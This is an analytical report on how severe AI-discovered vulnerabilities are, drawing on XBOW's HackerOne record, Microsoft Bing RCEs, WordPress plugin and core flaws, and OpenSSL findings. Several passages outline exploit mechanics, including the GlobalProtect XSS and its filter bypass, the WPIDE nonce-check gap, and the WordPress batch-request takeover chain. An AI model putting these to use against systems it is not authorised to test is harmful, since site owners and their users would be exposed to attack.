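Only 433 reports were resolved or triaged, but 885 had a severity rating. At least 452 of the rated reports, just over half, must have been duplicates, rejected or still waiting for a decision. XBOW says that programme owners assigned the ratings, but researchers can propose their own, so XBOW may have proposed some of the ratings on undecided reports.

This leaves the severity of the accepted bugs almost entirely unknown. Assuming all 433 accepted reports came from the 90-day period, the share of accepted bugs rated high or critical could range from 0%, if all 296 high and critical ratings belonged to other reports, to 68%, if all 296 belonged to accepted reports. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the published totals don't rule out either.

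Prins of HackerOne, which can see more of the record than outsiders can, told CyberScoop that XBOW's score was around 17, apparently on a scale from 1 to 50 that measures a bug's severity and reach. CyberScoop interpreted this as reflecting a focus on lower- to medium-severity flaws. The score and XBOW's own counts would both be consistent with its typical report being of medium severity.

### What the programmes accepted

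*The Road to Top 1* states that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue. This contradicts its own totals, which include 245 reports closed as informative or not applicable. Programmes accepted 433 (64%) of the 678 reports that were neither duplicates nor undecided.

Some of the rejected reports probably described real bugs. XBOW says that many of those marked informative went to programmes that exclude flaws in third-party products or don't accept certain classes, such as cache poisoning. A programme's rules can make a large difference to the share of reports judged valid. In the thread on frontpage, a commenter said that 22 of the agent's 24 closed reports to Walt Disney were valid (92%), compared with 3 of 43 to AT&T (7%).

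Commenters offered two explanations for the gap. One said that AT&T's programme excludes many more kinds of report and covers fewer domains. Another noted that Disney pays no bounties while AT&T pays up to $5,000, and suggested that the market for bugs might be efficient, in which case paid hunters would already have found and reported most of what the agent found at AT&T. The explanations differ in what they imply about target hardness, because only the second is about how thoroughly people had searched the sites. Two programmes are too few to distinguish between the explanations.

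The duplicates also provide some evidence on how hard the bugs were to find. If all 208 were real, someone had already reported 32% of the 641 real bugs the agent found. So other hunters could find many of these bugs, and had been searching at least some of the same targets. XBOW doesn't say who filed the earlier reports, though, and some may have been its own.

Most of the 303 triaged reports went to VDPs, so VDPs accounted for at least 152 of the 433 accepted bugs (35%), and probably many more. This supports the view that much of the record comes from softer targets, although an unpaid programme can still cover a well-defended site.

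### How much of it was XSS

XBOW lists RCE, SQL injection, XXE, SSRF, XSS, cache poisoning and several other classes among its findings on HackerOne, but it has never published how many belonged to each. Its blog posts from July 2025 describe an SQL injection, an SSRF that let the agent read a server's files, and a flaw in the mapping tool TiTiler. These posts show that the agent could find more than XSS, but not how often it did, because a company picks its most interesting bugs for its blog.

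*Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* makes the same objection to the blog posts, and adds that XSS is one of the easiest classes to find with a program and to use in training an AI system. Its 90% figure for XSS refers to XBOW's leaderboard score, not to the number of reports. If XSS also made up 90% of the reports, that would be hard to reconcile with the severity counts. Of the 885 rated reports, about 797 would have been XSS and 88 something else. Even if all 88 were high or critical, at least 208 of the XSS reports, or about one in four, would need the same rating, although a standard reflected XSS is only rated medium.

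A quarter isn't impossible, since some forms of XSS do more damage than others and HackerOne raises the severity of bugs on important assets. But XSS may have made up less than 90% of the reports, or some of the severity ratings may have been too high.

Dolan-Gavitt, who posts on Hacker News as moyix, replied to the critics that XSS was frequent in XBOW's findings mainly because it is frequent on the web. His slides for the Black Hat security conference in August 2025 allow a test of this claim on a different set of findings. XBOW had run its agent on web applications from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software. It started with about 25 million repositories and ranked packages by measures such as download count and date of last update. A language model also judged whether each package looked like a mature web application.

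This time XBOW ran the software itself, so it could plant secrets on the servers and in their databases. The agent also had the source code. It attacked each application 100 times for XSS, 100 times for SSRF, 100 times for reading files or running code, and 100 times for SQL injection if the application used a database. XBOW reported 174 vulnerabilities to the developers:

| Class | Share of reports |
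|---|---|
| Reflected XSS | 46% |
| Path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) | 10% |
| Open redirect | 9% |
| SSRF | 8% |
| XXE | 7% |
| RCE | 6% |
| Stored XSS (the site saves the script and serves it to later visitors) | 6% |
| Arbitrary file read | 3% |
| Server-side template injection | 1% |
| SQL injection | under 1% |

XSS of both kinds made up 52% of what XBOW reported, even though planted secrets had removed much of the advantage XSS has in validation and the agent made as many attempts at other classes. This supports Dolan-Gavitt's reply. But if the 90% figure is even roughly right for HackerOne, the prevalence of XSS alone doesn't explain it. The difference between 52% and 90% is what one would expect when XSS is the easiest serious class to validate from outside.

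The comparison is imperfect because the sites were different and the agent had source code in only one setting. The 174 reports were also a minority of XBOW's findings. Grunwald (2025), in *Black Hat*, reports that XBOW had a backlog of another 650, and that its greatest difficulty was finding the person responsible for security at each project. The shares could be different if XBOW had reported everything.

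### The flaw in GlobalProtect

XBOW's best-known finding on HackerOne is a flaw in GlobalProtect, Palo Alto Networks software that employees use to reach their company's network from outside. State espionage groups often attack edge devices and security products like GlobalProtect. XBOW says the flaw affected over 2,000 hosts.

*Breaking the Shield* (Muñoz, 2025) describes the agent's work step by step. XBOW told its agent to look for XSS on a website that appeared to be a GlobalProtect login portal. The agent tried the login page first and failed. It then wrote a script to look for other pages on the server, with help from a language model that had already learned many of GlobalProtect's standard addresses.

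One of these addresses returned a nearly empty configuration file. Muñoz, a security researcher at XBOW, says he would probably have moved on at this point. The agent listed settings that such a page might accept, and the server's reply repeated one of them exactly as the agent had sent it. This can allow XSS, but the reply was in XML, a data format in which ordinary web scripts usually don't run. After several failed attempts, the agent embedded its script in a type of image that XML allows, and the browser ran it. The agent then found the same weakness in a second setting and on another page.

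Palo Alto Networks soon released filter rules to block the attack while it worked on a proper fix. XBOW ran the agent against the filter, and the agent found a way around it within minutes. The company later updated its rules to cover more variants of the exploit.

The harm was limited. Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2025-0133 PAN-OS* gives the flaw a CVSS 4.0 base score of 5.1 (medium), then lowers it to 2.0 (low) because only proof-of-concept exploit code was known. Where customers have turned on the optional Clientless VPN feature, the scores are 6.9 and 5.5, both medium. An attacker has to persuade a user to click a link, and the main danger is a convincing phishing page that steals the user's password. The attacker can't use the flaw to change anything on the GlobalProtect portal or gateway. Palo Alto Networks knew of no attacks that had used the flaw.

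The case is some evidence about hardened targets, because a major security vendor sells this product to thousands of organisations and the agent found a flaw in it that nobody had reported. The agent noticed an unpromising page and adapted to an unusual data format, rather than just running a list of standard attacks. It also got past a defence that the vendor had built specifically to stop this kind of attack.

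However, the flaw was in the web pages around the product. The agent didn't break into the firewall, get past the login or corrupt the product's memory. Missing input checks of this kind are among the basic errors that Google found in the edge devices attackers exploited in 2025, so a security product can have weak web pages. A filter is also a fairly modest defence, because it leaves the flaw in place and has to recognise every variant of an attack. The case shows that the agent could find a web bug in an important product, but it is very weak evidence of how the agent would do against the product's better-defended parts.

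The GlobalProtect XSS flaw also shows how one bug can distort the totals. XBOW could have reported it to every HackerOne programme whose organisation ran GlobalProtect, and 100 such reports would make up over 9% of its submissions. Programmes that exclude third-party products would have closed those reports as informative, even though the flaw was real and the vendor hadn't known about it. XBOW hasn't said how many of its reports came from this flaw.

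### Critical bugs in Microsoft's services in 2026

By the time XBOW announced in August 2025 that it would stop pursuing the leaderboard, its agent had produced many reports but few well-documented critical ones. *Three Critical RCE Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Software Identified Autonomously by XBOW* (Waisman, 2026), published that April, describes three critical remote code execution vulnerabilities that the agent found in Microsoft's online services without access to source code. Microsoft scored each 9.8. Two were in Bing's image search, and the third was in the Microsoft Devices Pricing Program.

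XBOW's *A Shell Is Worth a Thousand Images* describes the Bing investigation. Bing lets users search with an image, and the agent noticed that certain images produced an odd server error. The agent never saw any direct output from the server, so it ran dozens of small experiments and inferred from the errors and search results what software was processing the images. The software was a converter that could be made to run commands, which ran with the highest privileges on several of Microsoft's production servers.

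XBOW nearly missed part of the result because its RCE validator recognised only the output of Linux machines, and some of the servers ran Windows. The validator treated successful attacks on those servers as failures until XBOW's system learned to recognise Windows output too. XBOW reported both Bing flaws to Microsoft.

These findings weaken the sceptics' premises about vulnerability class and severity. None of the three is XSS, and Microsoft, which had no reason to exaggerate the danger, rated them all critical. They also brought XBOW into the top ten of Microsoft's bounty leaderboard. But three selected successes don't show what XBOW typically finds, and XBOW hasn't published how many Microsoft services it searched or how many less severe bugs it found there.

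Whether the targets were hard is less clear. Bing is a valuable target that any bounty hunter could have examined, and Waisman says that findings like these take experienced researchers weeks. But XBOW itself says that none of the three is a new type of bug. The dangerous behaviour of image converters has been public since 2016. The pricing service had an equally old problem, which GCVE's *CVE-2026-21536* (2026) classifies as unrestricted upload of dangerous files. The record also lists the service as exclusively hosted, so the flaw was in something Microsoft runs on its own servers, not in Windows.

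Finding the Bing flaws took patience and good inference, but exploiting them was fairly simple once the agent had identified the software. Breaking out of a browser usually requires an attacker to manipulate memory, escape a sandbox and exploit a second flaw. The agent did not have to do the first two, and it could take control of the server without a second flaw because the converter already ran with full privileges.

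## Autonomous agents and human researchers across HackerOne

HackerOne has published a few combined figures for XBOW and the other autonomous agents on its platform. In October 2025, it announced that fully autonomous agents had submitted more than 560 valid reports (HackerOne, 2025). HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025), which covers the twelve months to 30 June 2025, puts the valid share of the agents' reports at 49%. Williams, in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*, writes that the agents made over 1,100 submissions and that 78% of the valid ones were XSS. Of 560 valid reports, that is about 437 for XSS and 123 for all other classes combined.

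A validity rate of 49% is probably better than the platform's average. In April 2026 HackerOne said that about 25% of all findings turned out to be exploitable, and that this rate had held steady, though the two measures may differ somewhat. XBOW's agent also had validators and human reviewers to filter out its mistakes, which most people who submit reports do not have.

HackerOne concluded that agents are best at matching known patterns and detecting "surface-level flaws like reflected XSS", much as traditional scanners do. The 78% figure supports this conclusion for the classes of bugs that agents reported. It is weaker evidence about severity, because HackerOne has not published how many of the 560 reports were low, medium, high or critical. It also has not said which classes made up the other 22% or how well defended the targets were.

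### How much of the total was XBOW's

XBOW may account for most of these reports. It published its count of nearly 1,060 submissions around the end of HackerOne's reporting year. At a 49% validity rate, 560 valid reports imply about 1,140 submissions in total, so if all of XBOW's fell within that year, other agents sent only about 80. Even if all 80 were valid, about 480 of the valid reports, or 86%, would be XBOW's. XBOW listed only 433 accepted reports, but another 158 were new or awaiting a decision, and programmes may have accepted some of them later.

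This estimate is rough because the two counts may cover different periods. But if it is close, HackerOne's figures for "hackbots" in 2025 mostly describe one product, with one company's choice of targets and one set of validators.

On the same assumptions, XSS made up between 74% and 91% of XBOW's valid reports. The 90% that critics quoted for its leaderboard score is near the top of that range. A share of 78% would also fit XBOW's severity ratings more easily. About 690 of its 885 rated reports would then be XSS. If all the others were rated high or critical, about one in seven XSS reports would also need a high or critical rating, compared with one in four at a 90% share.

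### What people report

The agents' 560 reports are less than 1% of the 84,900 valid reports that HackerOne counted that year, so the platform's totals are close to a baseline for human researchers, many of whom use AI tools themselves. In HackerOne's survey, 67% of respondents used AI or automation tools, and 23% of those who described how they used AI were building or using an automated agent.

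Human researchers also report XSS more often than any other class. The table shows total rewards divided by the number of valid reports for some of the classes in HackerOne's figures. These averages probably understate what a paid programme offers, since the counts appear to include reports to unpaid VDPs.

| Class | Valid reports | Share of all valid reports | Reward per report |
|---|---|---|---|
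| XSS | 13,197 | 15.5% | $635 |
| Improper access control | 8,787 | 10.3% | $1,001 |
| Information disclosure | 8,013 | 9.4% | $584 |
| Misconfiguration | 6,105 | 7.2% | $445 |
| Insecure direct object reference (IDOR) | 6,016 | 7.1% | $1,265 |
| Business-logic errors | 2,001 | 2.4% | $1,131 |
| SQL injection | 1,213 | 1.4% | $1,074 |
| SSRF | 822 | 1.0% | $1,851 |

An IDOR is an access-control flaw that lets a user retrieve someone else's record by changing an identifier in a request, such as an invoice number. HackerOne counts IDORs separately from other access-control flaws.

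The pattern also appears outside HackerOne. XSS was the most common class among more than 11,000 exploitable vulnerabilities that Synack (2026), a security-testing company, found in customers' systems in 2025 and analysed, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). An agent that finds more XSS than any other class is therefore similar to human researchers in this respect.

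XSS made up 78% of the agents' valid reports but under 16% of all valid reports on HackerOne, a fivefold difference. Dolan-Gavitt's explanation that XSS is common accounts for why it ranks first, but not for such a large share. Differences in the assets tested may explain some of the gap, since the platform total includes mobile apps, source code and hardware, but probably not most of it, because 96% of surveyed researchers test web applications. A more plausible explanation is that XSS is easy to confirm from outside a site, which fits its lower share of 52% in XBOW's Docker Hub tests.

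### Comparing severity

Across HackerOne, 23,700 of the 84,900 valid reports (27.9%) were high or critical, slightly below XBOW's 33%. The two shares are not directly comparable because XBOW's is not limited to valid reports.

The share of bugs rated high or critical also depends on the mix of targets. On HackerOne, it was 16% in government programmes, 21% in financial services, 24% in technology and 40% in retail. A researcher who switched from government to retail programmes could more than double their share of serious findings without becoming more skilled. XBOW has not published its reports by sector, so nobody outside the company can adjust for this.

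The choice of baseline can reverse the result. Synack rated 37% of its 2025 findings high or critical, which would put XBOW slightly below the human norm instead of slightly above it. These figures are enough to show that XBOW's reports were not unusually trivial for the industry, but they are too crude to rank the agent against human researchers.

### Can agents find business-logic flaws?

A common claim is that AI agents miss flaws in business logic and access control. For example, when an agent claims the same refund from a shop twice, the server returns two ordinary confirmation pages, so a validator has nothing to test. To recognise the flaw, the agent must know that the shop allows only one refund per order.

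A language model can probably infer that rule, because almost every shop has it. It has less information about a rule specific to one company, such as which managers may approve a payment above a certain amount. That rule may not appear anywhere in the code or on the website.

Access-control flaws are easier to check. An agent with two accounts can put a random string in an invoice belonging to the first account, then request the invoice from the second. If the string comes back, one customer can read another's data, and the only doubt is whether the owner intended this. An agent might create both accounts itself on a site with open registration, but it would usually need help to get them at a bank. Better access to test accounts could therefore improve agents' results on these flaws even if the models stayed the same.

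Researchers seem to think AI tools are worse at finding business logic flaws than authorisation flaws. When HackerOne asked them in mid-2025 what AI tools were weakest at identifying, 58% chose business logic, 39% chose multi-step exploits, and 27% chose authorisation issues.

The published counts don't show whether the agents of 2025 really missed improper access control, IDOR and business-logic errors, which together made up about 20% of all valid reports. The agents are unlikely to have matched that share, because XBOW probably sent most of their reports and named neither access control nor business logic among the main classes it found. A match is still possible, since 22% of the agents' valid reports were for something other than XSS. Even a low count would not show whether agents failed to notice such flaws or noticed them and couldn't confirm them.

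HackerOne (2026) surveyed 408 active researchers in the summer of 2026 for its next annual report. Kara Sprague, the company's chief executive, discussed the results that November in Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne’s CEO*. Business-logic flaws were the fastest-growing category for 72% of respondents, and 68% said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties. Sprague considers business logic the hardest part of a researcher's work to automate, followed by chaining vulnerabilities, which she says models are getting better at.

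The 72% figure is weak evidence that AI can't find these flaws. It shows where researchers are finding work, and someone who used AI to find a business-logic flaw would give the same answer as someone who found one without AI. Sprague calls the evidence "suggestive rather than conclusive" and declines to say how long people will keep their advantage.

Agents don't miss access-control flaws entirely. In the thread on frontpage, Dolan-Gavitt points to one that XBOW's agent found in Scoold, a question-and-answer platform, which let it bypass the login and read the server's configuration. However, a program could check the result, and this is a single example that XBOW chose to publicise. HackerOne's product chief, Nidhi Aggarwal, said in April 2026 that AI was "increasingly exploiting complex attack paths", which is hard to reconcile with the previous summer's survey answers about exploits with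 several steps.

HackerOne has a commercial interest in both positions. It sells access to human researchers, so it benefits when customers believe that people find bugs that machines miss. It also sells AI products, and Aggarwal was speaking at the launch of a service that helps customers check a surge of AI-discovered bugs. Sprague's admission that the evidence is inconclusive is more persuasive than the survey because a company that sells human expertise gains little from admitting this.

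### Severity as AI reports multiplied

The 2025 figures describe agents built on models that are now well over a year old. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) dates the start of AI-driven volume on HackerOne to February 2026, when more advanced models and tools came out. Lee calls January the end of a "human-only" era, which is an exaggeration given the hackbots of 2025, but submissions in the third quarter of 2026 were 130% higher than a year earlier. Space Security Sentinel's *HackerOne Exec Explains Key Security Trends in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that 16 "AI collectives", run by companies, individuals or groups, were operating on the platform by May.

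HackerOne reported in April 2026 that the share of high and critical vulnerabilities had risen during this surge to 32%, from a historical 26–28%. The surge should have lowered that share if AI tools found mainly trivial bugs.

Figures from Standoff Bug Bounty, a Russian platform, support the same conclusion. Коммерсантъ's *Баги от ума* (2026) reports that the platform accepted 4,700 reports in the first nine months of 2026, up from 3,200 in the same months of 2025. High and critical findings rose from 792 to 1,334, increasing their share of accepted reports from about 25% to 28%. They accounted for about 36% of the growth in accepted reports. The platform's product director named AI tools as the main reason for the rise in activity.

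Neither platform separates AI findings from human ones, and Sprague told Help Net Security that she could not give a reliable split. The rise in severity may have causes other than AI. According to Sprague, programmes now pay less, or nothing, for low-severity issues, so researchers may have stopped submitting them.

AI could also raise the average severity without finding any serious bugs itself. Bugcrowd (2026), another bounty platform, surveyed or interviewed more than 2,000 people and found that 82% of hackers used AI in their work, up from 64% in 2023. Bugcrowd says they automate the search for "low hanging fruit" and spend their own time on complex, critical flaws. If that is right, people whom AI freed from routine tasks found some of the additional serious bugs. The 2026 figures therefore suggest that AI has not brought bounty platforms only minor bugs, but they do not show how severe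 an autonomous agent's typical finding is.

### The price of a medium-severity bug

Sprague expects routine medium-severity bugs to earn less as AI makes them easier to find. In HackerOne's 2025 figures, the median bounty at computer software companies was $500 for a medium bug and $3,000 for a critical one. Programmes normally pay only the first person to report a bug, so a researcher's income can fall even if the listed bounty doesn't. For example, if the researcher's chance of being first drops from 60% to 30%, the expected payment for a $500 bug falls from $300 to $150.

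In the year to mid-2025, the average reward per valid XSS report rose by about 8%, as the number of reports fell by 14% and total rewards by 7%. The average reward per business-logic report fell by about 20%, as reports rose by 19% and total rewards fell by 5%. These changes are the opposite of what we would expect if agents had made XSS bugs easy to find and human insight into business logic scarce. But agents supplied only about 3% of valid XSS reports that year, probably too few to affect rewards.

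The pressure on bounties was clearer in 2026. Kommersant reports that Intel ended cash rewards on the Intigriti platform in September, and that Google temporarily stopped accepting reports to its open-source programme in early October. Google blamed a large increase in automated reports, most of them invalid. A programme that closes for that reason is responding to the work of reading invalid reports, so its closure isn't evidence that real bugs have become easier to find.

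Lower bounties will also change the record of reported bugs that people use to judge AI. HackerOne examined 68 cases between 2018 and 2025 in which a programme cut its bounties by at least 20%. In the following 12 weeks, 73% of the programmes received fewer valid reports than in the 12 weeks before, and the average decline was 22%. Some of that decline might have happened anyway, if programmes tended to cut bounties after an unusually busy period. Even so, if programmes mainly cut rewards for medium-severity bugs, accepted reports will probably shift towards higher severity whether or not agents improve. Attackers can use the same tools to find the bugs that go unreported.

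## WordPress plugins: critical bugs in weakly defended code

WordPress, the free software behind about a third of all websites, gets many of its features from plugins, add-ons that anyone can write. In May 2026, researchers from the security companies TrendAI and CHT Security presented an AI pipeline they had built in three days to search plugins for flaws. According to Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality*, the pipeline found more than 300 critical zero-days in 72 hours of scanning. "Zero-day" here means only that nobody had reported the flaw before, and the researchers did not claim that attackers were using any of them.

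Taken at face value, this result contradicts the sceptics on severity and probably on vulnerability class, but not on targets.

### How the pipeline worked

An AI model first searched a plugin's source code for possible flaws. The pipeline then installed the plugin in a disposable, isolated Docker container and tested the suspected flaws on the running site through an AI-controlled Chrome browser. This test removed more than 80% of the false positives. The researchers checked the remaining findings by hand before reporting them to the developers.

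The pipeline ran its own copy of each plugin, which let it confirm server-side flaws more easily than XBOW's agent could on HackerOne. The findings included remote code execution without a login, SQL injection, server-side request forgery and privilege escalation, in which a user gains rights they should not have. The pipeline could not test exploits that needed a working payment key, a valid user account or a code sent by text message.

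The AI used about 222 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Steven Yu, a threat researcher at TrendAI, put the average cost at about $20 per vulnerability, or roughly $6,000 for 300, which seems to leave out labour. Checking one finding by hand took 30 to 60 minutes, so checking 300 would take 150 to 300 hours, at least twice as long as the scanning.

### Who called the flaws critical?

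"Critical" appears to be the researchers' own label, since Help Net Security gives no CVSS scores and mentions no outside rater. It also does not say how many sites had installed the affected plugins. Its only hint of their popularity is that one plugin with a pre-login RCE had more than 1,000 GitHub stars, which count people who bookmarked the code.

Some of the flaws would probably score as high rather than critical under CVSS 3.1. An RCE that needs no login and no action by a victim usually scores 9.8, as in the earlier example. But an SQL injection that lets an outsider read the whole database without changing anything scores 7.5, and a privilege escalation that requires an ordinary account scores at most 8.8 if the damage stays within the same component.

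Another AI system, Wordfence's PRISM, searches the same kind of code but has generally found much less severe bugs. Wordfence says in *A New Threat Landscape Meets A New Kind of Defender* (2026) that PRISM works "purely autonomously" and had found 202 vulnerabilities by late July. Wordfence's *PRISM* lists the published vulnerabilities with their severity scores. The table compares 57 of these, dated 30 June to 23 July, with all the WordPress vulnerabilities that Wordfence (2026) counted in the week of 20 July.

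| | PRISM sample | All WordPress flaws, one week |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 57 | 223 |
| Critical | 1 (2%) | 9 (4%) |
| High | 5 (9%) | 42 (19%) |
| Medium | 51 (89%) | 172 (77%) |
| XSS | 26 (46%) | 70 (31%) |
| SQL injection | 15 (26%) | 25 (11%) |

The one critical flaw PRISM found let anybody reset another user's password in a plugin called SMS Alert. Most of the others were much harder to exploit, since Wordfence scored 49 of the 57 as requiring an account on the site, in some cases an administrator's. The weekly total includes some of PRISM's findings, so it is not a purely human baseline. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) also reports that about two-thirds of submissions to its bounty programme already involved AI by April.

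PRISM's findings are close to what the sceptics describe, so searching neglected code does not always turn up critical bugs. The TrendAI team may have looked only for severe classes of bug, picked weaker plugins or used "critical" loosely. A practitioner writing on anchor.host says that most AI findings in plugins are not both real and high impact, which fits PRISM's record better than TrendAI's. The 300 flaws are therefore a poor guide to the typical severity of AI findings in plugins, even if all of them are real.

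Formal severity scores can also be wrong. Patchstack and Wordfence publish many of the ratings for plugins, and a rating may be based on how the source code looks. In Sucuri's *The Illusion of a Lock* (2026), a guest researcher describes testing a plugin whose advisory reported a file-upload flaw with a score of 9.8. He could not reproduce a dangerous upload with the default settings, because the plugin had another file-type check that the advisory had not mentioned.

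### Why plugins yield severe bugs

Solo volunteers without a security budget maintain many of the more than one million WordPress plugins. The Sucuri researcher used Claude Opus 4.8 to help him review dozens of the smaller ones. In some plugins, he found functions that were supposed to clean an attacker's input but returned it unchanged. Other plugins checked that a visitor was a subscriber but not that the requested record belonged to that subscriber. Some protected private pages with "secret" links generated largely from the time.

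He chose these plugins because they were neglected. He thinks a plugin with 600 installations and no update for two years can be a better place to search than one with 200,000 installations and an update last week. The number of bugs he found is therefore a poor guide to how many he would find in harder targets.

WordPress plugins have many bugs because they are neglected, and the severity of those bugs comes mostly from what a plugin is allowed to do. A plugin normally runs as part of the website, with access to the same database and many of the same files as WordPress itself, and WordPress has nothing like a browser's sandbox to contain it. A mistake in a hobbyist's booking calendar can therefore expose every customer record or let an outsider take over the site, so even a flaw in little-read code can be rated critical.

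The pipeline's most inventive attack also involved severe harm and weak defences. The AI found a flaw that let it replace a plugin with an earlier version, recognised that the earlier version had exploitable flaws, and combined the two. Yu said nobody had prompted it to do this. This is evidence that the system can plan a multi-step attack, which the sceptics doubted, but the AI did not have to defeat memory protections or escape a sandbox.

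Yu said that the $20 cost "depends heavily on the security of the codebase" and that other software might not give the same results at that price. Help Net Security goes further and says that a hardened enterprise codebase would not yield bugs at the same rate or cost. That is very likely true, though the experiment did not test it.

Trend Micro, which owns the TrendAI brand, credits another of its projects, the ÆSIR platform, with 21 critical CVEs in AI infrastructure from NVIDIA, Tencent and others since mid-2025. This is far fewer than 300 in three days, but the difference is weak evidence of how hard each target was unless the hours spent and the amount of code searched are also known.

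### A reporter's first vulnerability

Finding a serious plugin flaw no longer requires much expertise. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, the CyberScoop journalist Otto (2026) describes finding one in six hours with two free language models and no coding experience. One of the models, Google's Gemini Flash 3.8, suggested targeting WordPress plugins that manage files. Otto wanted software that was neither abandoned nor as closely studied as Linux, and chose WPIDE, a file manager and code editor with more than 40,000 installations.

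The flaw was a cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. WordPress plugins guard against this with a nonce, a token that helps show that a request came from one of the site's own pages. *WPIDE ≤ 3.6.4* (Otto, 2026) explains that the plugin checked the nonce only when the page's name was exactly "wpide", so it skipped the check for seven of its other pages, which had longer names.

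An attacker could use one of those pages to save code that WPIDE would then run on the server. The attacker needed no account but needed a logged-in administrator to open the malicious page. That requirement lowers the score from 9.8 to 8.8, which makes the flaw high severity, although CyberScoop called it critical when describing the article. Patchstack validated the flaw within 24 hours, and the developer released a complete fix on 8 November.

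WPIDE was an easier target than its popularity suggests. Otto found a way around the developer's attempted fix for a CSRF flaw published in July, so this part of the code was already publicly known to have had problems. The plugin is designed to let administrators run code, so a forged request is enough to take over the server. Otto made the decisions himself, while the AI told him what to install and search for. His experience is better evidence of how far AI can help a beginner than of what an autonomous agent can do.

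### Better-reviewed code inside WordPress

Some WordPress code has had far more scrutiny. *A 0-day vending machine* (Pizzey) describes how the security company Intruder ran an AI pipeline on the 200 most popular plugins, which it chose because professional bounty hunters had searched them heavily. A conventional scanner cut each plugin into small pieces of related code, and Claude models decided which pieces an attacker could exploit.

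The pipeline found an SQL injection in Creative Mail, a plugin with more than 300,000 users, and wrote a working exploit without human help. The attack took two requests, one to store the malicious input and another to trigger it, and worked only on sites that also ran the shop plugin WooCommerce. The developer's checking tool had missed the flaw because a comment meant to silence a warning about one harmless variable switched off the check for the whole line, including a dangerous variable. TrendAI's pipeline found SQL injections hidden in much the same way.

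A human researcher had reported the Creative Mail flaw first. So the AI matched a capable person on a reviewed plugin, but the case also shows that people were still finding bugs in it. Pizzey says Intruder has found more flaws but doesn't say how many, so the yield from the 200 plugins is unknown.

WordPress core, the code that every WordPress site runs, is a harder target than the plugins. In July 2026 Adam Kues of Searchlight Cyber used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a way for an outsider to run code on a default installation. According to Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026), this was the first vulnerability of its kind in the core for almost a decade, and the search took about ten hours and $25 of computing.

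Akamai's *CVE-2026-63030 and CVE-2026-60137* explains the exploit chain. WordPress lets a program bundle several requests into one, but an error in this feature could make WordPress check a request under one set of rules and execute it under another. An attacker could exploit this to inject a database command, then manipulate stored data to act as an administrator, create an account and install a malicious plugin. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT*, exploit brokers would reportedly pay up to $500,000 for such a flaw. The price partly reflects how many sites run WordPress, but it also suggests that such flaws are rare.

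This finding is much better evidence against the sceptics than 300 flaws in little-known plugins, because the AI helped to find a bug of a kind that review had made scarce. However, Kues chose the target and steered the model, and we can't tell from one success how many similar searches failed. WordPress core also lacks many of the defences that make a browser bug hard to exploit, so it meets only half of the definition of a hardened target.

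### Mass exploitation

Plugins' weak defenses attract attackers who want to break into websites in bulk. A third of the exploited vulnerabilities in VulnCheck's count were in content management systems.

Even an obscure plugin can be worth attacking, because sending the same attack to another site takes almost no effort. Everest Forms Pro had about 4,000 active installations, according to The Hacker News, and a remote code execution bug that scored 9.8. TechRadar's *WordPress users beware* reports that Wordfence blocked almost 30,000 attempts to exploit the bug, most of them from two IP addresses.

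Vulnerabilities in small plugins could also expose many sites in total, even if no single plugin were popular. If each of 300 vulnerable plugins ran on 1,000 different sites, TrendAI's search, which cost $6,000 in computing, would expose 300,000 sites at two cents each. The figure of 1,000 sites per plugin is hypothetical, and many of the exploits might fail in practice.

Attackers already have plenty of published flaws to choose from, which reduces the value of finding new ones. The Everest Forms Pro flaw had a patch about a month before the attacks began. In the July week that Wordfence counted, 67 of the 223 flaws had no patch. But a flaw that only the attacker knows about exposes even owners who install every update. Yu expected attackers with similar pipelines to exploit more of these undisclosed flaws.

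Publishing a flaw can also prompt attackers to exploit it before site owners update. WordPress released its patch for the flaw Kues discovered on 17 July, and mass exploitation had begun by 19 July. The Next Web's *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress flaws, and AI found the way in* reports that decoy sites run by the security company watchTowr recorded tens of thousands of attempts. *Critical WordPress Vulnerability Exploited Immediately After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in September attackers began using another critical WordPress flaw within hours of its disclosure. When a defender's AI finds a bug first, site owners have a chance to update, but those who wait a week may be worse off than if nobody had found it.

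## curl, OpenSSL and SQLite: heavily reviewed open-source code

OpenSSL, curl and SQLite have had far more expert review than any WordPress plugin. OpenSSL is a library that programs use to encrypt internet traffic, curl transfers data between computers, and SQLite is a small database inside most phones and browsers. All three are written in C, which makes memory corruption possible, and specialists have spent decades looking for it. *cURL Security Assessment* (López, Michaels and Płatek, 2022) reports on one of several paid audits of curl.

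AI systems have still found new vulnerabilities in these projects. The maintainers of OpenSSL and curl have rated nearly all of those in their projects low or medium severity, whereas TrendAI reported critical flaws in little-known plugins.

### What AISLE found in OpenSSL

The security company AISLE began running an AI system on OpenSSL's source code in August 2025. According to AISLE, the first three flaws it reported had gone unnoticed for anywhere from about one year to more than 15. In January 2026 OpenSSL fixed 12 more, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* reports that some dated back to 1998.

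OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.5*, which covers one version of the library, credits AISLE with 20 vulnerabilities. *Vulnerabilities 3.6* adds one more, and the June 2026 advisory from OpenSSL (2026) adds two. The table sorts these 23 by type and by OpenSSL's severity rating, in which "moderate" means medium.

| Type of flaw | High | Moderate | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing outside a buffer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
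| Using or freeing memory already freed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reading outside a buffer | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Following a missing or invalid pointer | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Cryptographic or integrity error | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Excessive memory use | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 4 | 18 | 23 |

The sceptics' description fits the severity of the 23 findings, 78% of which are rated low, but not their class. None is a web bug, and the ten in the first three rows of the table are memory corruption flaws. The nine pointer errors make a program look for data at a missing or wrong address, which normally crashes it.

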